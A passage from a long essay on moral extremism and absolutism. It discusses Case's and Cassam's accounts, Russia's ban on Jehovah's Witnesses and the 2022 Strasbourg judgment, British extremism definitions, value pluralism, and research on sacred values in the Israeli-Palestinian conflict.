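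Case's clearest examples are Wheeler and Carry Nation. Nation attacked saloons in Kansas with hatchets she named Faith, Hope and Charity. Her first husband had died of drink at 29, leaving her with a sick child, and Case thinks that she and Wheeler sincerely wanted to end suffering. He suspects the same vice in William Laurence, a reporter who flew on the mission to bomb Nagasaki. Laurence wrote that one feels no pity for those about to die "when one thinks of Pearl Harbor". If Case is right, Laurence, not Anscombe, may have been the extremist about the atomic bombs.

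The account fits Brown well, since he had intense convictions and ignored Douglass's good advice. It clearly doesn't fit Adams, and it probably doesn't fit Garrison either, if Kraditor is right about how he treated disagreement. Case himself says Garrison's followers had a reputation as purists, but that Brown is the most plausible extremist among the abolitionists. He isn't sure whether the world needs more people like Brown or more like Adams, and suggests a society may do best with a few of each.

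Wheeler is harder to classify than Case suggests. His indifference to the deaths could have come from a professional lobbyist's callousness rather than a believer's blindness, and we can't tell which from a press statement. His debate with Darrow is better evidence. Darrow complained that drinkers could now be "poisoned without a trial by a jury", and in his printed reply Wheeler answers him on saloons, majority rule and the Constitution but never mentions the poison.

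It is also odd to explain a government policy by one man's vice when Treasury officials and chemists carried it out, perhaps without strong feelings about drink. *Mindsets and narratives* (2022), a commentary on Cassam's book, similarly criticizes his account for focusing too much on individuals and not enough on social causes. Case accepts that ordinary conformists do much of the harm, but says that zealots have to create the system first.

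### "When she should"

Case gives a shorter version of his argument in *What is Moral Extremism and Why Should We Care About It?* He says that a person is an extremist if an intense conviction makes her unwilling to qualify her beliefs "when she should". An absolutist about torture thinks that the rule against it should never be qualified. Before we can call her an extremist, we have to know whether the rule has exceptions, which is the point in dispute. A critic who uses the definition against absolutists is assuming that they are wrong.

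The longer definition leaves out "when she should", which makes the problem worse. It applies to anyone who, because of a strong conviction, won't take competing considerations into account in thought or behavior. An absolutist won't break the rule for any competing consideration, so every absolutist with strong feelings might count as an extremist. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan pointed out that nearly everyone is an extremist in this sense about rape, because we are against it all the time. Case quotes this remark and clearly wants a definition without that implication.

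He could reply that all vices work this way. Cowards are more afraid than they should be, and nobody thinks that makes cowardice an empty idea. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it means that calling someone an extremist only states the conclusion that their rule is too strict and can't help to establish it. Cassam's account of fanaticism has the same limitation, since it depends on whether the person's ideals are perverted.

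A better fix is to judge people only by how they handle evidence and argument, using standards they accept elsewhere. Do they notice facts that affect whether their rule applies? Can they state the strongest objection to it, and do they answer it? Do they reject evidence that they would accept if it supported them? An absolutist can pass this test. Someone who would never torture anyone can still listen carefully to the case for torturing a terrorist, admit that lives are at stake, and explain why they think it is wrong.

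The repaired test gives sensible results. Garrison passes on most counts, and Brown fails because he wouldn't listen even to a friend's advice about tactics. Wheeler fails because he cited deaths from drink as a reason for Prohibition but dismissed deaths from the poison. Anscombe's result is mixed because she answered many objections in detail but refused to argue with people who would consider executing an innocent person.

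The test also distinguishes refusing to listen from holding a strict position, which critics of extremism tend to treat as the same. A reader who commented on Case's short article listed five things that "pro-choice extremists" say. One is that abortion "isn't up for debate", and another is that every abortion must be legal and none could ever be wrong. The first is a refusal to listen, but the second is a strict position that a person could reach after hearing every argument on the other side.

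The test isn't completely neutral, because somebody has to decide how much listening is enough. Garrison would not have treated owning slaves as an open question, and few people now think he should have. The test also misses some very bad people. An official who calmly studied all the evidence and then chose to poison drinkers would pass, and we would need another word for what was wrong with them.

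### King and Goldwater

Some reformers have accepted the label. In April 1963 the police in Birmingham, Alabama, jailed Martin Luther King Jr. for leading a march against segregation, and eight white clergymen criticised the protests. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail", King wrote that he was at first disappointed to be called an extremist but gradually took some satisfaction in it. He called Jesus an extremist for love and asked whether people would be extremists "for the preservation of injustice or for the extension of justice".

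Barry Goldwater accepted the Republican nomination for president in July 1964, a month after voting against the Civil Rights Act. He told the convention that "extremism in the defense of liberty is no vice" and that moderation in the pursuit of justice is no virtue. Martin Luther King Jr. campaigned against him, and Goldwater lost 44 of the 50 states.

King's and Goldwater's remarks sound alike, and both imply that extremism is as good as its cause. However, King combined his cause with a strict rule against violence, while Goldwater named an aim in his remark without setting any limit on the means. This doesn't show that he would have accepted any means, but anyone with a cause could make the same statement.

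Case replies to Goldwater that nobody is an extremist for liberty in the abstract. People pursue particular ideas of liberty, and they can do so recklessly. Cassam thinks King was only partly right and should have defended radicalism instead of extremism, because an extreme mindset and extreme violence are bad even in a good cause. Cassam's position is tidier than King's, but it gives up King's best point. King's critics were using "extremist" to avoid discussing segregation, and by accepting the word he forced them to return to it.

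King called himself an extremist, but in the same letter he also said that he stood between black people who had grown used to segregation and black nationalists who had come close to advocating violence. By warning that millions might turn to the nationalists if white people rejected his nonviolent movement, he was asking his readers to compare him with somebody more frightening.

### How tactics change what looks extreme

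Researchers have tested whether extreme tactics reduce support for a movement and whether they make other groups in it look moderate. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The experiments compared reactions to milder protests and to protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The protesters included animal rights activists and opponents of abortion.

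In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of them, they also became less supportive of its cause, largely regardless of their prior views on the issue. They considered the tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters. Activists may not expect this, since an earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, found that activists were willing to use such tactics because they thought the tactics would win over the public.

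But a movement usually contains several groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how one group's behavior affects support for another in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about two animal rights groups. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human consumption of animals. Its members either marched peacefully, or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, with some advocating violence. Each participant read about one of the four combinations of goals and tactics, then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

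The second experiment did the same with climate groups and used different scales for the answers:

| Average rating of the peaceful group | Animal rights: other group radical | Animal rights: other group moderate | Climate: other group radical | Climate: other group moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.25 | 5.01 | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Identification with it | 4.44 | 4.09 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.15 | 2.28 | 14.9 | 19.1 |

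"Radical" and "moderate" in the table refer to the other group's tactics. The peaceful group gained support when the other group was more violent or disruptive, apparently because it seemed less radical by comparison. The gain was very small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. In the first experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the peaceful group by 0.24, so the loss was about four times the gain.

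The design may also exaggerate the gain, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. In real life, people might hear about the violent group first and assume months later that the peaceful one is similar.

A radical aim had a different effect from radical tactics. Participants supported the group that wanted to end all use of animals for food 1.93 points less than the group that wanted better farms, a drop about twice as large as the one radical tactics caused. But the radical aim made no clear difference to how much they supported the peaceful group, although they identified with the peaceful group slightly more when the other group's aim was radical.

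The experiment gives little support to one defence of Garrison. Kraditor argues that his demand for immediate emancipation was practical, because the more abolitionists asked for, the more anyone who met them halfway would have to concede. In the experiment, asking for more mostly made people dislike the group that asked. But it tested reactions over a few minutes, and Garrison had more than thirty years to change what Americans thought was reasonable. Surveys of bystanders also don't measure how a movement's enemies will respond. After Pottawatomie, supporters of slavery in Kansas took up arms rather than comparing Brown with gentler abolitionists.

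## Jehovah's Witnesses banned as extremists in Russia

Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian movement that began in the United States in the nineteenth century. They have kept their strict opposition to war, unlike Garrison, who gave his up when the Union fought the slave states. Nazi Germany executed more than 200 Witnesses for refusing to serve in its army. Russia banned the movement as extremist in 2017 and now imprisons members for holding religious meetings.

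Witnesses refuse to join an army, wear a uniform or take up weapons. They refuse blood transfusions, even to save their lives, because they believe the Bible tells Christians to abstain from blood. They don't vote or stand for office, since they owe their allegiance to God's kingdom. Apart from the duty to preach from door to door, most of these rules are prohibitions. The harm from keeping them falls mainly on the believer, who may go to prison or bleed to death.

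One objection is that people who refuse to fight leave others to defend them. Witnesses reply that they will do civilian work instead, provided it has no connection with the military. Russia's constitution allows this, but civilian service is getting harder to obtain. Forum 18, which reports on religious freedom, quotes the Witnesses as saying that in 2025 the authorities rejected significantly more requests for civilian service than they granted.

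### From banned books to a banned religion

Russia's law against extremism originally covered only acts associated with violence or calls to violence. Parliament removed that condition in 2006. The definition still included terrorism, but also stirring up "religious discord" and claiming that people are superior or inferior because of their religion. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022), a deputy prosecutor general wrote to regional prosecutors in January 2007, naming the Witnesses among several foreign religious groups. He conceded that such groups' activities "do not formally violate the provisions of Russian law", but told prosecutors to make sure that officials were searching the groups' publications for extremist material.

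In 2009 a court in Rostov dissolved the Witnesses' organisation in Taganrog and banned 34 publications. It relied on experts who had found that the texts portrayed other churches negatively and urged people to leave them. A court in Krasnodar banned four publications even though experts had reported that the texts, while claiming superiority over other religions, didn't call for enmity or violence.

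These bans turned ordinary religious activity into an offence. Once a court had declared a book extremist, anyone who possessed copies and meant to hand them out could face a fine. One man fined 1,000 roubles had been a Witness since 1959, and a Soviet court had sentenced him to six years in prison in 1972. A court could also dissolve a local organisation if officials found new signs of extremism within a year of warning it.

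On 20 April 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the Witnesses' national headquarters and all 395 local organisations, and ordered the state to confiscate their property. It reasoned that courts had already banned eight local organisations and 88 publications, and that the headquarters had failed to stop further offences after a warning. The other 387 organisations had never faced a charge of extremism. The Supreme Court refused to let the local organisations take part in the case, then rejected their appeals, saying its decision didn't concern their rights.

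The government maintained that the country's 175,000 Witnesses could still practise their religion individually. Dennis Christensen, a Dane living in Oryol, kept meeting with other Witnesses, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison for continuing the work of a banned organisation. Its evidence was that he had opened and locked the hall, organised the cleaning, chosen speakers and collected donations. An appeal court held that organising such a group in itself showed that his motive was religious hatred.

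By September 2021 the authorities had charged 559 Witnesses. *Jehovah’s Witnesses*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts the number prosecuted by October 2025 at 883, based on the group's own data. The Russian human rights organisation Memorial gives a minimum of 1,039 in its *List of Jehovah’s Witnesses Facing Prosecution (updated)* (2026), though the two sources may count cases differently. European Times' *Infiltration of Jehovah’s Witnesses’ Bible studies by FSB spies* (2025) reports that 175 were behind bars that November. The two oldest, both 74, had just received three-year sentences.

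According to Jehovah's Witnesses' *A Thousand Years for Their Faith* (2026), the number of raids and new defendants rose in 2025. In late August 2026 a court sentenced six more people. Trevelyan (2026), in *Jehovah's Witnesses say six believers sentenced in Russia*, reports the group's account that an informant for the security service had posed as a bereaved woman seeking comfort. Reuters' *Four Jehovah's Witnesses convicted of 'extremism' in Russian-annexed Crimea* (2026) describes a case that November in which four Witnesses were convicted and one was sentenced to eight years. Six other Witnesses had already received eight-year sentences, the longest so far.

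### The judgment of June 2022

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 7 June 2022 that Russia had violated the Witnesses' freedom of religion, expression and association. It objected mainly to the law's definition of extremism, which required neither violence nor hatred. Prosecutors could therefore use the law against peaceful worship, and believers could not know in advance what would count as extremist.

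The court accepts that insulting, ridiculing or slandering vulnerable groups can amount to inciting hatred, so a state may restrict some speech that does not call for violence. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments, had recommended a narrower rule, under which Russia would treat "stirring up discord" as extremist only if it involved violence.

The court answered the charge that the Witnesses proclaimed their own superiority by saying that followers of almost every religion consider it true and others false. They may say so and try to convert people peacefully. Several Orthodox priests and worshippers had testified that the Witnesses' texts offended them, but the court held that people in a democracy must tolerate others denying their beliefs.

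The Russian case had some support on this point, since one expert had found "elements of hatred" towards other Christian churches, which the Witnesses' texts portrayed as Satanic. The judges replied that harshly criticising a belief system is different from inciting hatred against the people who hold it, and that the Rostov court had not identified any passage that incited such hatred. This distinction may not comfort people who are told that their church serves Satan, but without it a government could ban most missionary religions.

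The Rostov court had also blamed the Taganrog organisation for a death. In March 2004 Ms S., one of its founders, was in a serious traffic accident. She repeatedly refused blood transfusions and died three weeks later of her injuries, blood loss and organ failure. Prosecutors took no interest in the organisation's role until 2007, after they had received orders to investigate the Witnesses.

The Strasbourg court held that a competent adult may refuse treatment, however irrational the choice seems to others. The patient had to have made the decision herself, and the Russian courts had found no evidence that anyone put improper pressure on her. The judges took the same approach to military service. Witnesses had tried to persuade fellow conscripts not to serve, but the conscripts were free to walk away, and choosing legal civilian service is not a refusal of civic duty.

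The court told Russia to release all imprisoned Witnesses, who then numbered 91 according to The Moscow Times (2022). It also ordered Russia to pay about €3.5 million in damages and to return the confiscated property or pay another €60 million. Russian lawmakers quickly passed legislation to stop enforcing the court's judgments, and in September 2022 Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The court still rules on events from before Russia's exit. Jehovah's Witnesses' *Unlawfully Prosecuted* (2025) describes a decision in favour of 28 more believers that October.

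### Children and shunning

Ms S. was an adult who had helped found her congregation, so her case doesn't settle what to do about people who never chose the rules. A young child can't decide to die for a religion, and courts in many countries will order a transfusion when parents refuse one. In 1990 an English court authorised transfusions for a 15-year-old boy with leukaemia who shared his parents' objections. When he turned 18, he refused further transfusions and died.

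The English court kept him alive until he could legally choose, but his choice may not have been entirely free. He had grown up among people who taught him that accepting blood was a grave sin. Witnesses also expel members who commit serious sins and don't repent, and other Witnesses, often including relatives outside their household, then largely avoid them. They treat someone who willingly accepts a transfusion and doesn't regret it as having left the religion. Congregations can also expel baptised teenagers. A patient who refuses blood may therefore fear losing everyone they know.

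This weakens the Strasbourg court's conclusion about pressure. The judges were reviewing the work of Russian courts that had hardly looked into the matter, so the lack of evidence of pressure doesn't show that there was none. Fear of being shunned can affect a patient even if nobody mentions it at the bedside. Ms S.'s fellow believers were involved in her treatment, since they brought her medicine to use instead of blood, and a doctor testified that the medicine was the wrong kind. None of this shows that she wanted a transfusion, and her husband confirmed that she had firmly refused one.

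The evidence about children in Taganrog was also weak. One father objected to his former wife taking their child to religious activities. An official described a 16-year-old who had fallen behind at school because she missed classes for religious meetings, though she eventually graduated. The Rostov court also complained that the Witnesses' children didn't belong to sports leagues or study music. The Strasbourg judges noted that the Russian court had not heard from any of the children or found any abuse, and held that such decisions belong to parents. That is surely right about sports leagues, but it doesn't address the worry that a child may grow up unable to leave without losing their family.

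Even so, a state can deal with these harms without banning the religion. A court can order a transfusion for a particular child. Norway withdrew the Witnesses' registration and state subsidy over shunning in 2022, and its courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful, but Norwegian Witnesses could go on meeting. Russia's ban does not protect children from a dangerous refusal of blood, and it sends parents to prison. Russia's Supreme Court also advised that parents could lose their rights for involving children in a banned association. The education ministry recommended "resocialisation" for the children of both ISIS members and Witnesses, although the Witnesses, unlike ISIS, are nonviolent.

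In Cassam's scheme, the Witnesses' pacifism makes them ideological extremists. They share a few traits of his extremist mindset, such as a concern with purity and the expectation of a catastrophe followed by a paradise. But their persecution is real, and they visit outsiders at home in the hope of saving them, which people who hate outsiders don't usually do.

The lack of exceptions to the Witnesses' rules has little to do with either side's case. If the Witnesses allowed a transfusion whenever it would save a thousand lives, their rule would no longer be absolute, but Ms S. would still have refused blood. Orthodox priests would have been just as offended, and a child who wanted to leave would have just as much to lose.

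### Two British tests

Britain has no crime of extremism, but its government has a definition that officials use when deciding which groups to fund or work with. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* defines extremism as promoting an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn parliamentary democracy, or to create conditions in which others can do so. "Intolerance" means an "actively repressive approach" rather than just strong opposition or dislike, and merely holding a belief is never extremism.

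This definition would not cover the Witnesses, because it applies to efforts to overturn democracy outside the law, not to a belief that democracy will end. They expect God to replace every human government, including Britain's, but they do not try to bring this about themselves.

The UK government's *Protecting What Matters*, a policy paper published in March 2026, keeps the previous government's wording of the definition but criticises that government for failing to use it consistently. It promises new training for officials and an annual report on extremism. It also calls for universities to watch for non-violent extremism, including "divisive or intolerant narratives" that can reasonably be linked to terrorism. In *Radicalism*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Jarvis (2026) confirmed that the government was introducing the definition across its departments and reviewing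 the rules on which groups they may work with.

Critics doubt that the definition is narrow enough. Lowe argues in *New UK Definition of Extremism* that its terms seem to cover groups that people wouldn't normally consider extremist. The definition's effect also depends on whether officials follow its wording. Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* describes an internal paper, reported in November 2026, that listed concerns about immigration and changing social values among the characteristics of "Christian extremism". Such concerns aren't extremist under the definition, however strongly somebody holds them. An official who used that list to identify extremists would repeat part of Russia's mistake, though with much milder consequences.

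The other British test comes from equality law and decides which beliefs employers and businesses may not discriminate against. In 2009 an appeal tribunal considered the case of Tim Nicholson, who had worked for the property company Grainger and believed that climate change imposed moral duties on everyone. It held that a philosophical belief qualifies for protection if it meets five conditions:

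- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is a belief, not just an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life.
- It is cogent, serious, coherent and important.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and doesn't conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

Strictness can help a belief qualify for legal protection. In January 2020 a tribunal ruled that ethical veganism qualified, in a case Jordi Casamitjana brought against the animal welfare charity that had dismissed him. He avoided all animal products and preferred walking short distances to taking a bus, because buses might hit insects or birds. Someone who only cuts down on meat would find it harder to show that a serious and coherent belief governs their life.

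Strictness briefly counted against Maya Forstater, a researcher who lost her position at a think tank after saying that people cannot change sex. In 2019 a tribunal called her "absolutist in her view of sex" and decided that her belief failed the last condition, partly because it thought she would refer to people by the sex she considered correct even if this violated their dignity. An appeal tribunal overturned the decision in 2021, holding that a belief fails this condition only if it is comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or promotes violence or hatred in the gravest forms.

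The two tests would probably treat some strict believers as follows:

| Person | Extremist under the 2024 definition? | Belief protected by equality law? |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witness who refuses to fight or accept blood | No | Yes |
| Catholic who campaigns lawfully for a total ban on abortion | No | Yes |
| Vegan who avoids all animal products | No | Yes |
| Vegan who threatens farmers with violence to make them quit | Yes | Yes, but not the threats |
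| Neo-Nazi who keeps quiet about it | No | No |
| Neo-Nazi who recruits others | Yes | No |

The vegans hold the same belief, and one of them is an extremist only because of the threats. The government's definition requires some attempt to promote an ideology, so the quiet neo-Nazi isn't an extremist, but an employer who found out about his beliefs could dismiss him without breaching the ban on belief discrimination. Neither test depends on whether a moral rule has exceptions.

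### Do extremists lose any freedom?

Value pluralism is the view, associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there are many basic values, that they can conflict, and that no general rule settles every conflict. Some pluralists use it to argue that restricting anyone's freedom sacrifices something of moral value, even if the person is a violent extremist.

Opponents of pluralism think that one general rule settles moral conflicts, and that freedom means being able to do what the rule allows. So police who stop a bomber take away none of his freedom, because the rule never allowed the bombing. Pluralists understand freedom as the absence of interference, so for them the bomber does lose some. The loss is trivial compared with his victims' lives, but it is still a reason against interfering, so the state needs a stronger reason to interfere.

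Pluralists add that a single rule can't explain why the state should protect people from themselves. For example, a rule that adults may do anything that doesn't violate someone else's rights gives no reason to stop Ms S. from refusing blood. Anyone who wants to stop her needs another principle, such as that her life matters more than her choice. They then have two principles that can conflict, as pluralists say we all do.

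The Russian courts reasoned much like the pluralists' opponents. In 2013 the Constitutional Court held that a judge's declaration that a text is extremist is enough to make it a real threat, and that the state must confiscate it. The Supreme Court called the 2017 ban proportionate without considering what 175,000 believers would lose, which a pluralist judge would at least have had to consider.

However, counting this loss might not have saved the Witnesses, because a pluralist prosecutor could have agreed that they were losing something valuable and still insisted that national security mattered more. Pluralism provides no formula for weighing the two, so the argument would still have depended on whether the Witnesses were dangerous, and the government had no good evidence that they were. Someone who believes in a single rule of equal liberty for all can also oppose the ban, on the grounds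 that peaceful worship doesn't break that rule.

Pluralism is more helpful when a child needs a blood transfusion. A judge who orders one to save the child's life is right to do so, but the parents still lose the freedom to raise their child according to their religion. That loss gives the judge another reason to ask first whether a treatment without blood would work equally well.

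## Bargaining over land held sacred in Israel and Palestine

Many Israelis and Palestinians say their people must never give up certain things, whatever they would get in return. For some Israelis, this means any part of the biblical Land of Israel, which includes the West Bank. For many Palestinians, it means Jerusalem, or the right of refugees to return to homes inside Israel that their families lost in 1948. Psychologists call these sacred values, meaning values, religious or not, that people refuse to trade for money or other material goods.

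Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, found that people who held the land sacred were angrier at some offers than at others, and that adding money was one of the worst things a negotiator could do.

### Three versions of each peace deal

The researchers surveyed 1,855 people in the West Bank and Gaza. Of these, 601 were Jewish settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state, and 535 were Palestinian refugees. The other 719 were Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. Most Palestinian suicide bombers had been student members of Hamas.

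Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. To find out who held a sacred value, the researchers asked whether any benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. Among the settlers, 46% said that no benefit could ever justify surrendering any of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% said the same of compromise on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees said it of the right of return. The researchers called these people "moral-absolutists". The others didn't rule out compromise under extreme circumstances.

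Each group took part in two experiments about hypothetical peace deals, all of which would create a Jewish state and a Palestinian state. A random third of the participants read a basic deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
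|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
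| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
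| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and no refugees settle there | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

When the deal came with an added benefit, people without a sacred value were less angry and less supportive of violent opposition to it. Among absolutists, the benefit increased both anger and support for violence. This happened in both experiments with students and both with settlers, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way.

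The symbolic concession made absolutists less hostile. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger or disgust among students and of joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Odds differ from percentages, so if 30% of students would have been intensely angry at the basic deal, halving the odds would bring that down to about 18%. For settlers, cutting the odds by three quarters would bring 30% down to about 10%.

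These are large effects for a sentence added to a survey question, but the evidence is weaker in places. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even then, the symbolic concession's effect on settlers' average support for violence narrowly missed the usual cutoff. Some of the questions about violence asked people to predict how much their own side would support it, not whether they would support it themselves. The published charts show how far answers moved from the average, without showing how many people supported violence in the first place.

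### Why an offer of money backfires

The absolutists must have been reacting to the offer of money itself, because putting an infinite value on the land would not explain why the money made them angrier. If someone gives keeping the land lexical priority over everything else, a deal that surrenders it is unacceptable with or without $100 billion. The money should make no difference, or make the deal very slightly better. A threshold deontologist should also find the deal no worse with the money.

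The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already studied this reaction. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* by Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) defines a taboo tradeoff as one between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a life and money, and a tragic tradeoff as one between two sacred values, such as one life and another. On this account, merely considering a taboo tradeoff damages a person's standing. For example, someone who thinks carefully about how much money they would take for their child has failed as a parent, even if they decide not to sell.

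One experiment gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert can pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, who is five, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there is one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old who is just as ill. Robert decides either quickly or after long thought. The participants' outrage at him, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

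| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of spending the money on the hospital | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on the hospital instead of saving Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other child | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other child instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising over a choice between two children, but worse of him for agonising over a choice between a child and money, even if he saved the child in the end.

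People also wanted to make up for having thought about such tradeoffs. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about a list of things that might be bought and sold, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer for a campaign against selling adoption rights if they had just read the list. What counts as taboo depends on a person's politics, since the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, were hardly bothered by any of it.

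This explains the results in Israel and Palestine quite well. Adding money turns a painful compromise into a sale, and anyone who accepts it has put a price on Jerusalem. The symbolic concession turns the deal into a tragic tradeoff, since each side now gives up something sacred. The side making the concession also recognises that the other has suffered a loss. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once somebody has redescribed it as tragic or routine.

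An alternative explanation is that the absolutists saw the symbolic concession as a sign that the other side was serious about peace, but Ginges and colleagues found that it didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed. Other explanations for the backfire are harder to rule out, and they may differ from offer to offer. A Palestinian might see $1,000 a year per family as an insultingly low price for East Jerusalem, or see any payment from Israel as a bribe. Neither applies to the settlers who were promised a life free of terrorism, but they may have thought the promise was naive or dishonest.

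Interviews with leaders suggest that symbolic concessions might matter in real negotiations too. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, said that if Israel apologised for "our tragedy in 1948", the two sides could discuss the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each first wanted a verbal concession on something the other side held sacred. But leaders may say such things to sound reasonable to a visiting researcher, and not all of them did. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, the head of Islamic Jihad, telling Atran in 2009, "I will not accept the existence of Israel."

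### How firm is "never"?

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that people who say they would "never" trade off a value have thought very hard about it. He calls such values "protected values". *Protected Values* (1997), which he wrote with Mark Spranca, describes them as absolute rules about actions rather than consequences, close to what philosophers call constraints. People who hold them therefore tend to think that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if their refusal wouldn't save any trees.

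Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold such rules when challenged. They asked 50 students about 13 acts, including cutting down an old forest, buying clothes made by children and removing dying patients' organs without consent. In 57% of their answers, the students said the act was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify the act, such as a cure for a disease. The students could do this about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10% of their "never" answers.

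Other versions had mixed results. In one experiment, participants had to think up counterexamples for half of the items. "Never" answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed at about 46% on the rest. In another, the challenge made no significant difference overall. So some people drop "never" when they think of a counterexample, but most don't. Several participants still answered "never" after writing down an exception. They may have been careless or thought the exception was too far-fetched to count.

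People who said they would never accept a harm were more willing to accept it when it was only a risk. Participants considered a genetically modified wheat that might cause allergies or wipe out wild species. Some said that a given harm was unacceptable at any probability, or even that they would reject the wheat if it did no harm at all. When the benefit was certain, these people approved the wheat 43% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 8% of the time if it was one in ten. They behaved like absolutists with a risk threshold, although most of them had probably never thought about one.

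Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This is too strong, since many of their participants would not change their minds, and it may be less true of people with more at stake. A settler who changes his mind about the West Bank may lose his home and his friends, a risk that a student in Philadelphia does not face when she changes her mind about rainforests.

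The two lines of research agree, though, that people can weigh one sacred value against another. When Baron and Leshner made people choose between two protected values, such as famine relief and protecting endangered species, in about two thirds of cases they saw nothing immoral in cutting either. Ginges and colleagues also say that because people can make such comparisons, sacred values don't have infinite value. This makes sacred values less rigid than the strictest philosophical absolutism, under which killing an innocent person is wrong even if the other side has also broken a rule.

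### Follow-ups in other conflicts

Atran later reported the same backfire effect in surveys and experiments with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, in an essay published by the Library of Social Science (2018). A passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) describes the effect for values that were not religious at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear technology. This suggests that governments can turn an ordinary policy into a sacred value within a few years. However, much the same researchers did all of this work, so although they have repeated their result, it is not clear that their critics could.

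*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found in experiments that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice than with what the violence would achieve. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found, also in experiments, that warning non-religious Israelis that the conflict threatened their country's democracy could change their attitudes. This would plausibly work better than a payment, since it sets one important value against another instead of putting a price on either.

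None of this has produced a peace agreement. Popular support for a negotiated settlement has been falling on both sides, according to *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, which tested whether Israelis could learn from the peace process in Northern Ireland. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off committed fighters "could well backfire" and that businesslike negotiations would probably fail. The warning about buying off fighters follows fairly naturally from the experiments, but the prediction about negotiations goes much further. Negotiators bargain with leaders over months, and a leader can accept money quietly while announcing a symbolic victory. The experiments compared offers with and without money, and offers with and without a symbolic concession, but they didn't test a deal that had both, as a real agreement probably would.

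### Moral conviction and intolerance

Other researchers study a broader concept than sacred values, which Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls moral conviction. She measures it by asking people how strongly their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs or based on fundamental questions of right and wrong.

Someone with a high score on this measure feels that the issue is a moral one, but may still weigh all the considerations, so it doesn't measure absolutism. For example, a person can have a strong moral conviction that the government should allow abortion until 24 weeks, with several exceptions after that, and Singer presumably has a very strong one about famine relief.

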